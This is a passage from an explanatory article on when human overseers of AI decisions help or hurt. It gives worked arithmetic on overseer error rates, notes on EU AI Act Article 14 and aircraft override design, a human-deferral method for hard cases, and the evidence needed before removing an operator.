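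Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, each with two options. The person overseeing it reverses 70 per cent of its wrong decisions, but also 5 per cent of its right ones.

| Mistakes per 1,000 decisions (invented figures) | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions the overseer leaves alone | 60 | 3 |
| Right decisions the overseer reverses | 40 | about 50 |
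| AI and overseer together | 100 | about 53 |

The same overseer halves the mistakes of a poor AI and makes those of a good one about five times as common. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its wrong decisions that the person reverses, and *f* the share of its right decisions that they reverse, the person reduces the total only when

*h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

This overseer has a ratio of 14, so the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 6.7 per cent. An AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time requires a ratio above 4, and one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time requires a ratio above 99. In practice, complacency would probably lower *h* as the AI improved. An overseer who never intervened would have no effect.

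However, some mistakes do more harm than others. A judge who wrongly overrules an algorithm may put someone in jail, whereas an operator who wrongly ends AI control of a cooling system wastes some electricity. With the better AI, the overseer prevents 7 mistakes and causes about 50. The overseer is still worth having if each prevented mistake would do more than about seven times as much harm as each one caused. A cheap and safe fallback therefore strengthens the case for keeping a human overseer, even one with mediocre judgement.

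The case for removing the person is stronger where intervening is dangerous or there is no time to think. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let the automatic system overrule the pilot in certain situations, while others let the pilot overrule the system. The European Parliament once proposed adding to Article 14 that people should not interfere if doing so would increase the risk or harm performance. The version it approved in 2024 left that out, so the Act protects people's power to intervene without requiring evidence that they improve the result.

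Designers can also divide the work so that people handle only the hard cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to contain the right one. The machine goes ahead if the set has a single answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the machine's set. This resembles Bainbridge's leftover job, but the person has a real choice to make and knows that the machine could not narrow the set to one answer. The method does not help when the machine produces a single answer that is wrong.

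Before removing an operator, a company would need good evidence that the AI is reliable, and that evidence is slow to collect because serious failures are rare. If an AI makes 30,000 independent decisions without a serious mistake, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 in 10,000. A system that acts every five minutes would make that many decisions in 104 days. But consecutive decisions are far from independent, and a good record in summer is weak evidence of how the AI would handle a winter storm. CISA also warns that AI models can become less accurate as a plant's processes change, so somebody would have to keep repeating the test after the operator had gone.
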